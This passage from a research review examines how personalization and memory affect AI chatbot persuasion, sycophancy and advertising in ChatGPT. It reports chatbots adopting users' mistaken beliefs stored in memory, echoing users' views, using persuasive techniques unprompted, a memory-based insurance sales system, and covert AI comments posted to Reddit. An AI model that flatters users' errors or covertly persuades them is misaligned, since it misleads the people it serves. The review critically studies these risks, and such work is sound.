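| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks persuasive replies, used with open models | 2.32 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The gain may have been small because even the untailored chatbot could respond to people's own reasons, which should be especially useful to a persuader. A British adult who has just written down why she opposes a policy is quite likely to repeat her reasons when a chatbot argues for it.

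### Why facts mattered more than the listener

Hackenburg and colleagues also assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. The basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.34 points. A prompt that emphasized facts and evidence produced the largest effect of the eight, 10.60 points. Two strategies that depend heavily on the listener did significantly worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the other person's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the person's experiences and listens without judging.

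The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 when given the other prompts. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim.

This could explain why a profile added so little. Knowing that somebody is 34 and votes Labour doesn't give a model any more facts about rail fares, and a striking figure about fares may impress most people. If so, a model would be more persuasive if it added a fact than if it learned more about the listener.

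The evidence that the number of claims explains persuasion is limited. The researchers randomly assigned the information prompt, so the prompt did increase persuasion, but it may have changed more than the number of claims. Across the eight strategies, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.76, but with so few strategies to compare, the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Information density counts checkable claims whether or not they are true, so it doesn't measure how much people learn.

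A second group of experiments tested both facts and tailoring. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The standard chatbot was given information on which candidate the participant preferred, how likely they were to vote and which issue they cared about most. It also received a paragraph or so in which the participant explained their views on that issue.

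In Poland, 523 people used this standard version and 518 used an untailored version. The untailored chatbot had none of the personal information. It was also instructed not to adapt to the person's concerns, arguments, questions or background during the conversation, which makes this a much stricter test than only withholding a profile. The chatbot could briefly acknowledge each message, but then had to return to reasons that would appeal to a broad audience.

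People who talked to a standard chatbot arguing for Karol Nawrocki ended up 9.9 points closer to him on a 100-point scale than people who talked to one arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski. Forbidding tailoring reduced this gap by 1.6 points, with an interval from a reduction of 6.0 points to an increase of 2.9 (P = 0.49). The data are therefore compatible with either no gain from tailoring or a large one. A separate version that avoided facts and evidence reduced the gap by 7.7 points (interval 3.7 to 11.8).

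The 9.9-point gap is between two chatbots that persuaded people in opposite directions, so each accounts for roughly half of it. It makes sense to halve the Polish tailoring estimate too before comparing it with the British one. This gives a gain from tailoring of about 0.8 points for a single chatbot, with a range of −1.4 to 3.0. The British figure of 0.43 is well within that range.

In the article's peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers told a reviewer that personalization is not necessary for large persuasive effects. The Polish results support this, because more than 8 points of the gap remained without personalization, but they don't show that it adds nothing. In the American experiment, chatbots that responded more to a person's specific beliefs and concerns were also more persuasive, but the researchers did not randomize this. People who are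 open to changing their minds may write longer and franker messages, which would give a chatbot more to respond to.

Tailoring is a poor explanation for one secondary result that seems to favour it. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the standard chatbot that argued for him increased their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with the one that argued for his opponent, Nawrocki. This difference disappeared without tailoring, but it also disappeared in a version that kept all the personal information and lost only the detailed advice on how to persuade. Nawrocki's supporters showed no similar loss.

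It is also unclear whether people in these experiments suspected that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), states that participants knew this. But according to the article's supplement, researchers in the American experiment told people in advance that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. People who expect persuasion may resist it, so the effects could be smaller when a chatbot's purpose is obvious.

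### What an untailored chatbot still hears

Even a chatbot without a profile can tailor its replies to what people tell it during the conversation. Most of these comparisons therefore measure only the added effect of giving the chatbot a profile beforehand, a limitation that a larger sample would not remove.

Suppose a chatbot that can use no personal information moves people by 6 points, one that responds to what they say moves them by 8.5, and one that also has their profile moves them by 8.9. The total gain from personal information is 2.9 points, but an experiment that compares only the last two chatbots would find a gain of 0.4. That is the correct figure for adding a profile, but it would greatly underestimate the effect of disclosure in general.

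The size of this problem probably differs between the experiments. The British conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns, so people had plenty of time to explain themselves. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants defended a side that software had assigned them, so their messages revealed less about what they really thought. GPT-4 could also write only one or two sentences at each stage. An untailored opponent therefore learned little about participants, and a profile could add more information. That might be why the estimated gain was larger in the debates, but chance could also explain it.

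The Polish experiment addresses the problem directly by instructing the model in one version not to tailor its replies. However, the model still reads every message and may use some of what it reads. A chatbot that acknowledges a question and then talks about something else may also irritate people. If so, some of the difference between the two versions would come from that irritation, and the estimated gain from tailoring would be too high.

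Comparing conversations with written messages is another way to estimate how much more persuasive a chatbot is when it can respond to what people say. In the British experiments, some people read a 200-word message instead of talking to the model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than its written message, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points more persuasive. They report these differences as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 points is nearer 48% of the 6.1-point effect of GPT-4o's written message. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o retained between 36% and 42% of their original change in attitude.

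In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for conversation. Alongside the generic and tailored written messages described earlier, they tested two kinds of six-turn conversation about immigration or school teaching. GPT-4 either argued directly or conducted a motivational interview, a counselling technique in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change. All four approaches moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, although the researchers had predicted that tailored messages would beat generic ones, that conversations would beat both, and that the interview would do best.

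The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. If conversation made an effect of 2.5 to 4 points 41% to 52% larger, it would add between 1 and 2.1 points. Argyle and colleagues designed their studies to detect differences of 2 points or more, so those studies could easily have missed an advantage of the size that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

In the motivational interview, GPT-4 gave participants no new information or arguments and worked only with what they said, yet it changed opinions about as much as the versions that argued. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that facts account for most of the persuasion. Listening to people and giving them facts may both be effective. All four versions may also have worked for some simpler reason, such as prompting people to reconsider a question they had answered a few minutes before.

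Even if conversation were reliably more persuasive than a short message, the difference would not measure the effect of tailoring, because a conversation also has room for many more claims. At 0.30 points per claim, ten additional claims would account for the whole 3-point difference, even if the chatbot learned nothing about the person. However, some of those claims will have answered the person's own objections, and no existing count separates facts relevant to that person from facts the chatbot would have used on anybody.

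In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then tried to rebut that evidence, and belief in the theories fell. The experiment doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed, because every conversation intended to change a belief was personalized, as Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) point out in *Personalized to Persuade*. Later work by Costello and colleagues attributes the effect to the facts and evidence that the chatbot presented. But facts and tailoring are hardly separate causes when, for example, a believer cites the way a tower collapsed, because he needs facts about that tower and the chatbot can supply them only if he mentions it.

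### Good and bad ways to use personal details

A model can use personal information badly. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in Britain to judge a fictional flood-barrier project. Participants read an expert assessment that recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, and decided whether to approve the budget. They then questioned an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated.

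The assistant used the same prepared counterarguments with everyone. For half the participants, it explained these arguments with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies, introduced by a line such as "Let me explain it based on your background in [subject]". Its tone was also either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and warmth alone had a similar effect. An assistant that was both tailored and warm was almost as persuasive as the neutral, untailored one, and the 3.6-point difference could be due to chance. References to a person's hobbies may seem natural from a friendly assistant and odd from a formal one.

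This is good evidence against one kind of tailoring. The assistant did not choose arguments to suit the person, and tailoring such as an analogy from gardening does not strengthen the case against a flood budget. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, which may have diluted the arguments. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the separate negative effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer statistically significant. One advantage of this experiment over the others is that participants mostly chose from a fixed list of questions, which gave the untailored assistant little opportunity to tailor its answers.

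Tailoring and warmth affected people's decisions less than their confidence ratings. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, and neither tailoring nor warmth made a detectable difference. Yazan and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to follow an AI over experts. However, the assistant always spoke last and the experts could not reply, so the order may explain part of the shift.

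A chatbot with more information about someone may also shift its position towards theirs. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read a statement on one of 50 controversial topics or debate the topic with a standard or personalized chatbot, and tracked the positions of both the people and the chatbots. People hardly changed their opinions, but the chatbots moved considerably towards the views they were supposed to argue against, which resembles sycophancy. Personalization increased both shifts.

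In those debates, either side's opinion was most likely to change when the participant told a personal story. Few other findings connect disclosure during a conversation with what happens next. However, Jiang and colleagues did not assign people to tell stories, so the stories may not have caused the changes. Someone who is already beginning to waver may be more willing to talk about her own life. The result also means that disclosure can protect a person's opinion, because a model may stop arguing in response to a moving story.

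The largest apparent gain from tailoring comes from information that people did not disclose. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In two of each person's four conversations, the model received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone without mentioning the measurements.

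Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the sensing signals. Across all four conversations, their opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing than without it (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without it.

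The 0.57-point effect equals about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, more than twenty times the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. A true effect of that size is unlikely. Small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large estimate can reach statistical significance. The interval here is also wide, from about 1 to 18 points.

The signals may not have been responsible either. The model without sensing also lacked the instruction to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone. With sensing, the model asked questions in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% without, so it made more plain assertions. Giving some participants a chatbot that received another person's heart rate would show whether accurate signals matter or whether any instruction to adopt a more confident tone is enough.

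After the first two conversations, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Ratings then fell, and the advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Everyone learned of the sensing at the same point, so the study cannot separate any protective effect of disclosure from the effects of tiredness or of having argued twice already.

### An uncontrolled test on Reddit

All of these experiments used paid or recruited volunteers. In 2025, it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had run a more realistic experiment by secretly posting AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum mentioned earlier. Some comments drew on personal traits that a model had inferred from the user's earlier posts. A draft paper reported that the AI comments persuaded users far more often than human ones did. After an outcry about the lack of consent, the researchers decided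 not to publish it.

The draft's figures deserve little weight. Other researchers can't check the analysis without a published paper and its data. The forum's awards are also public, and some users may give them out of politeness. The success rate of ordinary commenters is a poor baseline because nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI replies. Still, the episode shows that a group with modest resources could profile strangers and argue with them without their noticing.

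### An experiment that would isolate disclosure

A better experiment would control both what a chatbot learned beforehand and what it can learn during the conversation. For example, researchers could test whether disclosures help a chatbot persuade homeowners to install a heat pump. Participants would first spend ten minutes getting help with their household budget from a chatbot. One might mention that her baby sleeps next to the boiler cupboard, and another that he may have to sell the house. A few minutes later, a second chatbot would argue for heat pumps, and the researchers would randomly assign what information it could use.

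| Group | What the second chatbot can use |
|---|---|
| Control | There is no persuasive conversation |
| Screened | Questions and comments about heat pumps, with personal details removed |
| Ordinary | Everything the person says in the second conversation |
| Informed | Everything the person says in both conversations |
| Misinformed | Everything the person says in the second conversation, plus a stranger's disclosures from the first |

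For the screened group, software would rewrite each message to remove personal details before the chatbot received it. "Would the noise wake my baby?" would become "How noisy is it?" The chatbot could still give a sensible answer, which avoids the rudeness of the Polish design. The rewriting would remove more than personal details from some messages, so researchers would need to check whether these participants found the answers evasive.

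Comparing the ordinary and screened groups would measure how much more persuasive the chatbot is when it can use what people reveal during the conversation, which existing experiments mostly leave out. Comparing the informed and ordinary groups would measure what earlier disclosures add, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The misinformed group would show whether the details need to be accurate, or whether a chatbot persuades just as well with any personal material and an instruction to use it.

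A sixth group could spend ten minutes discussing an impersonal subject, such as the planets, before talking to the screened chatbot. Comparing this group with the ordinary screened group would show whether confiding in a chatbot makes people easier to persuade even when the chatbot can't use what they said. Moon's work on exchanging intimate information with computers suggests that confiding might have this effect.

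The researchers would have to give every version equally good instructions and count the factual claims in each. Otherwise, if a profile made the chatbot give longer answers, the result could be mistaken for an effect of tailoring. They should also record who installs a heat pump or at least asks for a quotation, because confidence ratings and decisions can respond differently, as they did with the flood budget.

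Sample size is the main obstacle. If the true gain is 0.43 points and answers have a standard deviation of 25, each group would need about 26,000 people for the confidence interval around an estimate of that size to exclude zero. Adjusting for starting opinions could reduce this to about 9,400 if starting and final opinions correlated at 0.8, but six groups would still need more than 56,000 people in total. A gain of 3 points would need only about 530 people per group, even without the adjustment. Researchers with ordinary budgets would therefore do best to start with decisions on which people have very different objections, where disclosure could increase persuasion most.

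## What memory changes over repeated use

In most of the experiments described so far, a person talked to a chatbot once, and the chatbot's information about them was a few minutes old. Someone who uses the same chatbot for months gives it far more information. They also become familiar with it, which could make its advice more persuasive even if it stored nothing. To measure the effect of memory, researchers have to compare people who repeatedly use a chatbot with memory to people who use one without memory just as often.

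### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared three versions of a chatbot in a five-day study of relationship advice. The 992 participants talked for 15 to 20 minutes a day to a chatbot that had no stored information (the control group), summaries of earlier sessions (the memory group) or a description based on a questionnaire (the survey group). The memory and survey groups rated their chatbots as clearly more personalized than the control group did.

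The table gives the results in standard deviations, as the researchers calculated them. Dashes mark outcomes that they did not measure after every session.

| Outcome | Change per session, all groups | Memory compared with control | Survey compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Perceived competence | +0.15 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
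| Perceived usefulness | +0.12 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Depth of the conversation, as participants rated it | +0.12 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Personal disclosures, counted in the messages | +0.13 | Rose by a further 0.08 per session | No clear difference on average |
| Willingness to act on the day's advice | +0.08 | −0.35 in the first session | −0.41 in the first session, then a further rise of 0.05 per session |
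| Impossible suggestions accepted in a final task | – | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Plausible suggestions accepted in the same task | – | +0.17 | No clear difference |
| Comfort with asking a human expert for advice | – | No clear difference | +0.29 |
| Approval of seeking advice from chatbots | – | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| Approval of seeking emotional care from chatbots | – | −0.16 | No clear difference |
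| Regret about sharing information | – | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Finding the chatbot creepy | – | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Most of the changes over the five days happened in all three groups. Closeness, for example, rose by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale between the first session and the last, whether or not the chatbot remembered anything. All groups also became more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI. Akbulut and colleagues attribute such changes to repeated exposure. But the topics also changed, from the foundations of a healthy relationship on the first day to planning a difficult conversation on the last, which could make people feel closer to whoever was helping them. And about 10% of those who finished the first session dropped out, perhaps including some who liked the chatbot least.

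Memory's clearest effect was on disclosure. The memory group's disclosures increased faster than the control group's, although its members did not rate their conversations as any more intimate. The memory group averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation and the control group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences, which are useful for tailoring. If the result holds up, a chatbot that remembers what users disclose leads them to disclose somewhat more, which gives it more to remember.

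The results on advice are harder to interpret. After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That could explain the survey group's result, but the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. However, both personalized chatbots had a long set of rules about how to personalize, including one about matching the user's tone, that the control chatbot lacked. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions may explain the early gap. The same problem affects every other comparison with the control group, since the instructions differed on all five days.

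Participants ended the study more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking people fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. The researchers speculate that a chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and so replaces human advisers more easily. This doesn't explain why comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot recalled nothing.

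None of these outcomes measures persuasion, because the chatbot had no position to argue for and was instructed to let the user guide the conversation. The closest measure is a single question about whether participants would act on the day's advice, and memory did not raise their answers. In the final task, people listed uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant, which is very different from changing one's mind about a loan. The memory group accepted on average about half a suggestion more than the control group, but the increase was limited to plausible suggestions.

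An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues describe, also found that giving a chatbot access to past chats did not affect how appealing people found it or their social and emotional health. But that access did make people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool. This finding does not show whether people are easier to persuade by something they see as a friend.

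### How memory can increase sycophancy

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that renting is throwing money away. The chatbot replies that this depends on local prices and how long he plans to stay, and he repeats his view. The memory software may store "User believes renting is a waste of money" and discard the reply. When he asks months later whether to buy a flat, the chatbot receives his belief without its earlier reply, so it is more likely to agree with him.

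In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect with MIST, a set of 598 questions with accepted right answers about science, medicine and morality. For each question, a model invented a plausible mistaken belief. Two models then acted out a short conversation in which a user insisted on the belief and an assistant gently corrected it. Five models then answered the question with either the full conversation or only what one of three commercial memory systems had kept from it.

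The researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly with no conversation at all, and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. The rates for the moral questions were as follows:

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
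| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

On science and medicine, the rates were much lower, at 1.5–5.7% with the full conversation and 2.8–14.4% with memory. Memory raised the rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and memory system, and slightly lowered it in the other.

Much of the problem came from what the memory software left out, not from knowing too much about the user, since the models with memory had less information than the models with the full conversation. In one variation, the simulated assistant either agreed with the user's mistake or firmly contradicted it. Contradiction reduced the rate on the moral questions from 24.8% to 15.7% for Zep but only from 43.7% to 42.1% for Mem0, apparently because Mem0 stores mainly what users say. If the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Memory also helped when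 the user was right. Models that had first answered a moral question wrongly switched to the right answer about 87% of the time with Mem0, compared with 72% with the full conversation.

Bensal and colleagues identify extraction, the step that picks out what to store, as the main cause. They tested the effects of extraction and the prompt separately. With a minimal prompt, giving the model extracted memories instead of the full conversation raised the rate on moral questions from 12.6% to 27.7%. Keeping the full conversation but presenting it in the prompt used for memories had a smaller but still considerable effect, raising the rate to 21.4%.

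They then tried three remedies on Mem0, which had a rate of 41.0% on the moral questions. Warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5%, including the assistant's replies in the extraction step reduced it to 20.3%, and replacing extraction with a summary of the whole conversation reduced it to 12.8%. Only the warning made the system worse at recalling facts, by 1 percentage point. The researchers used a crude method to include the assistant's replies, relabelling them as the user's messages, so the software tended to record the mistake and its correction as one confused opinion belonging to the user. Even with summaries, the rate was about twice that for the full conversation.

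### Stored beliefs in answers that should be neutral

The MIST questions have definite answers, but many questions people ask chatbots don't. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored beliefs influence open-ended answers that ought to be the same for everyone. They gave 18 models a list of about ten memories of an invented user, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. One example of a bad answer recommends decorating a lodge with mounted animals because the user believes taxidermy is honorable.

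A model judged each answer on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as failures. The headline median failure rate for sycophancy was 97.8%, which counts a question as failed if any of three attempts failed. For a single attempt, which is closer to what a user would see, the median was about 87%. GPT-5.2 did best, at 36%, and Grok 4 worst, at 99%.

These rates don't show how often memory distorts answers in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, then kept those that also caused failures in other models. Without any memories, five models failed about 30% of the time on the same questions. Part of that may be an artefact, because the judge could see the memories and might have marked an answer as agreeing with beliefs the model had never received. The rise from about 30% is better evidence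 of memory's effect than the 97.8% alone. In a check on 50 questions, giving models memories from a different invented user reduced sycophancy failures to between 6% and 42%, so the content of the memories mattered.

GPT-5.2 failed on 36% of these questions, but with memory it adopted the user's wrong answer on only about 3–4% of the MIST science questions. The tests measure different things, since a model can get every fact right and still write an answer that favors the user's opinion, for example by giving someone who wants to buy a flat five reasons to buy and one to keep renting.

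PersistBench also tests whether memories from one part of a user's life affect answers about another. The median failure rate was 53%, again counting the worst of three attempts. For instance, details about education often turned up in answers about health.

Some remedies reduced both problems but made memory less useful. One passed on only memories similar enough in meaning to the question. Its strictest setting reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed to use helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. Having another model choose the relevant memories reduced leakage between subjects but hardly affected sycophancy. The man's opinion of renting is relevant to a question about buying a flat, so a filter for relevance will let it through. Instructing models not to treat a user's beliefs as facts worked fairly well for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the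 other three models tested remained highly sycophantic.

### What happened with real users' histories

Both of these tests used invented people. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) instead collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students at American colleges, who sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had several models answer new questions with and without this material.

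The first set of questions asked for advice about personal conflicts, and a model judged whether each reply found any fault with the person asking. A short memory profile increased agreement with the user by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations but did not change significantly with the profile, and GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user, since adding artificial conversations that weren't the user's own made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 9%.

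In the second set, the models explained political topics, and the students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views. The histories made a difference only when the model could infer those views, which GPT-4.1 Mini did at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students and Claude for 45%. For those students, the histories raised the ratings by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This form of sycophancy, echoing a person's views, therefore depends directly on what that person has disclosed.

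People don't necessarily prefer answers that use memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past questions, written with and without memories about the person asking. They preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time, preferred the one without it 41.9% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. When the prompt encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, preference for the answer without memory rose to 49.3%. A chatbot that mentions what it remembers whenever it can may therefore lose some of the goodwill that would make it persuasive.

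### Reinforcing a belief or changing it

Agreeing with the man that renting wastes money reinforces something he already thinks, whereas persuading him to take a mortgage from a particular lender moves him towards a position that benefits somebody else. The evidence that memory does the first is considerably better, but the studies of sycophancy measured what models wrote, not what users believed afterwards. Work by Cheng and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues cite, partly addresses this by showing that sycophantic advice made people less inclined to behave considerately in conflicts with others. That experiment concerned sycophancy in general, so the evidence that stored beliefs lead to agreeable replies, and that those replies make users' opinions firmer, still comes from separate studies.

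Sycophancy can get in the way of persuasion. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues ran, personalized chatbots drifted towards the views they were supposed to oppose. A lender whose chatbot deferred to every stored opinion would struggle to sell a mortgage to somebody who distrusts banks. Sycophancy and persuasion might also work together, though none of the studies in this section tested this. If the man's profile records his opinion of renting, the chatbot could begin by agreeing with it and then present the lender's mortgage as the obvious conclusion.

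Chatbots also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) had five models answer simulated users who asked for information or advice on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, then searched the replies for 40 persuasive techniques and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657. Of popular Reddit comments on the same questions, 63.4% used at least one. Logical appeals were the most common technique in the models' replies, appearing in 68.9%, followed by framing (presenting information in a way that favours one interpretation) in 34.3%. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of the models' replies offered encouragement.

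The near-universal figure depends on a very broad definition. Giving a reason counts as a logical appeal, so almost any helpful answer would qualify. Poungpeth and colleagues detected persuasion techniques but did not test memory or measure whether anyone changed their mind. Still, their results are a reason to think persuasion can occur even when no company has added a sales instruction. The man who asks about buying a flat will receive an answer that gives reasons and emphasizes some facts over others. If the model has his profile, the profile can influence which reasons and facts the answer contains, even if nobody intends to change his mind.

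### Simulated customers over ten years

Some researchers are building systems that would use memory to persuade people over long periods. Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, designed one to sell motor insurance and tested it on 60 invented customers. Each customer talked with the system about renewing a policy at least once a year for a decade. Between conversations, the customers could have accidents, marry or lose their jobs, which changed how they negotiated.

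The system summarizes each conversation, but unlike an ordinary chatbot, it also records estimates of the customer's trust and price sensitivity, which sales strategies have worked on them, and what discounts they asked for and received. It keeps its most persuasive replies to each customer, with explanations of why they worked. When the customer returns, it adds the relevant records to the prompt. Someone who once agreed to buy after being offered a small discount might get the same offer again.

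A model scored the replies for persuasive appeal. When a small model wrote the replies, the full system scored 4.10 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the same model without memory. With a stronger model, the full system scored 4.74, only slightly above the 4.68 for a much simpler method that keeps a running summary. People who compared the small model's replies with those of another memory system judged that the full system made more progress towards a sale in 44 of 75 cases and less in 20.

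Removing any single part of the system, such as the record of discounts, reduced the small model's score to between 2.2 and 2.6, well below its score with no memory. This casts doubt on the scores, because if memory were simply helping the model understand the customer, removing one part should not make it score worse than it does with none. The choice of judge is also a problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored the replies and wrote most of the customers' lines. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also found, from participants' choices, that AI judges favour answers with memory considerably more often than users do.

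Real policyholders can compare prices, ask a relative or ignore the message. An insurer could learn more by randomly assigning customers to a chatbot with or without memory of past renewals, then comparing how many renewed and what they paid.

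## Advertising and sales inside chatbots

A driver who opens an insurer's chatbot knows the insurer wants to sell her a policy. The commercial purpose is less obvious in a general assistant such as ChatGPT, where people ask about everything from recipes to divorce. OpenAI began selling advertising space in ChatGPT in February 2026, so the company and its advertisers can benefit from what users disclose.

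Users can gain too. When the divorced teacher in the earlier example asks about leasing a car, an advertisement might show her a cheaper lease than any she had found. But if it persuades her to sign a lease she can't afford on one salary, she loses while the leasing company and OpenAI still make money.

When advertisers pay for views, OpenAI earns the same whether or not anyone responds, but when they pay for clicks, it earns more if people click, which gives it a stake in persuasion. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases.

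Charging per click can make a very small effect valuable. Suppose an advertiser pays $3 per click and 1% of viewers click, so 1,000 views earn OpenAI $30. If tailoring raises the rate to 1.2%, two more of those viewers click and revenue rises by a fifth, to $36. A company with over a billion weekly users could profit from an effect too small for most of the experiments described earlier to detect.

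Some of the extra clicks could still come from people who would have signed a lease anyway.

### Choosing, writing and steering

A company can use a conversation to sell in three ways, which people often discuss as if they were one.

| Practice | What might happen when the teacher asks about a lease | Known use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an advertisement | Software picks a leasing company's advertisement because of her question, or because she once mentioned living on one salary | ChatGPT and Meta's apps |
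| Writing the advertisement for her | Software rewords the advertisement to stress low monthly payments | ChatGPT adapts advertisements to the conversation, but use of a stored profile for the wording is not established |
| Steering the assistant's recommendation | The assistant's own answer favours the advertiser's lease | Tested in experiments; OpenAI says that advertising does not affect ChatGPT's answers |

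The teacher would find it much harder to discount a sales pitch inside an answer than to ignore an advertisement below it, because she asked for advice and the pitch would look like advice.

### How an advertisement reaches a ChatGPT user

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, starting with adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, a low-cost subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (21 October) gives a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The more expensive subscriptions have no advertisements, and neither do accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18.

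OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT* asks advertisers for "context hints", which describe the conversations in which a product might be relevant. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* also advises them to write many versions of each advertisement, each with a different angle. A leasing company might supply one about price, one about reliability and one about how little paperwork is involved. Choosing between these versions for a particular user is a simple form of tailoring, even if nobody writes anything new for them.

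*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that when the teacher asks her question, a language model interprets what she wants from several turns of the conversation and runs an auction among advertisers. The software always uses the current conversation. If she has ad personalization on, it may also use her past chats, ChatGPT's memories of her and her responses to earlier ads. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that she can switch off the use of past chats and memory separately, or all personalization at once. She would still see ads related to the current conversation.

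OpenAI brought advertisements to 31 European countries in August 2026 but did not initially offer personalized ones in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version in which users must opt in to personalization. Until they do, the software picks ads based on the topic of the conversation, their approximate location and their type of device.

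The advertisement is labeled and appears below the answer. According to OpenAI, the advertising software is separate from the model that writes the answers, and advertisers can't alter or rank what ChatGPT recommends. ChatGPT doesn't receive the advertisement unless the user chooses to ask about it. But personalized ad selection may use ChatGPT's replies in the current conversation. If the teacher's stored profile leads ChatGPT to write about leases for people on one income, that reply can influence which advertisement she sees.

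OpenAI does not place advertisements near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. The woman who asked about sleeping pills should therefore have seen none beside that answer. She could have seen one a month later when she asked about a loan, because OpenAI accepts some financial advertisers. The rule covers where advertisements appear, but the help page doesn't specify whether a remembered health problem can affect which advertisement accompanies a later question on another topic.

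### What the advertiser learns

OpenAI promises not to give advertisers anyone's chats, memories or personal details. They receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

Advertisers can still learn something from a click, because they may add tracking codes to their links that identify which advertisement a visitor came from. If the leasing company wrote one version of its advertisement for conversations about managing on a single income, it can guess that people who click it have been discussing their finances. The guess will sometimes be wrong, because context hints only guide the matching, and OpenAI said at the launch that it would prevent very narrow targeting.

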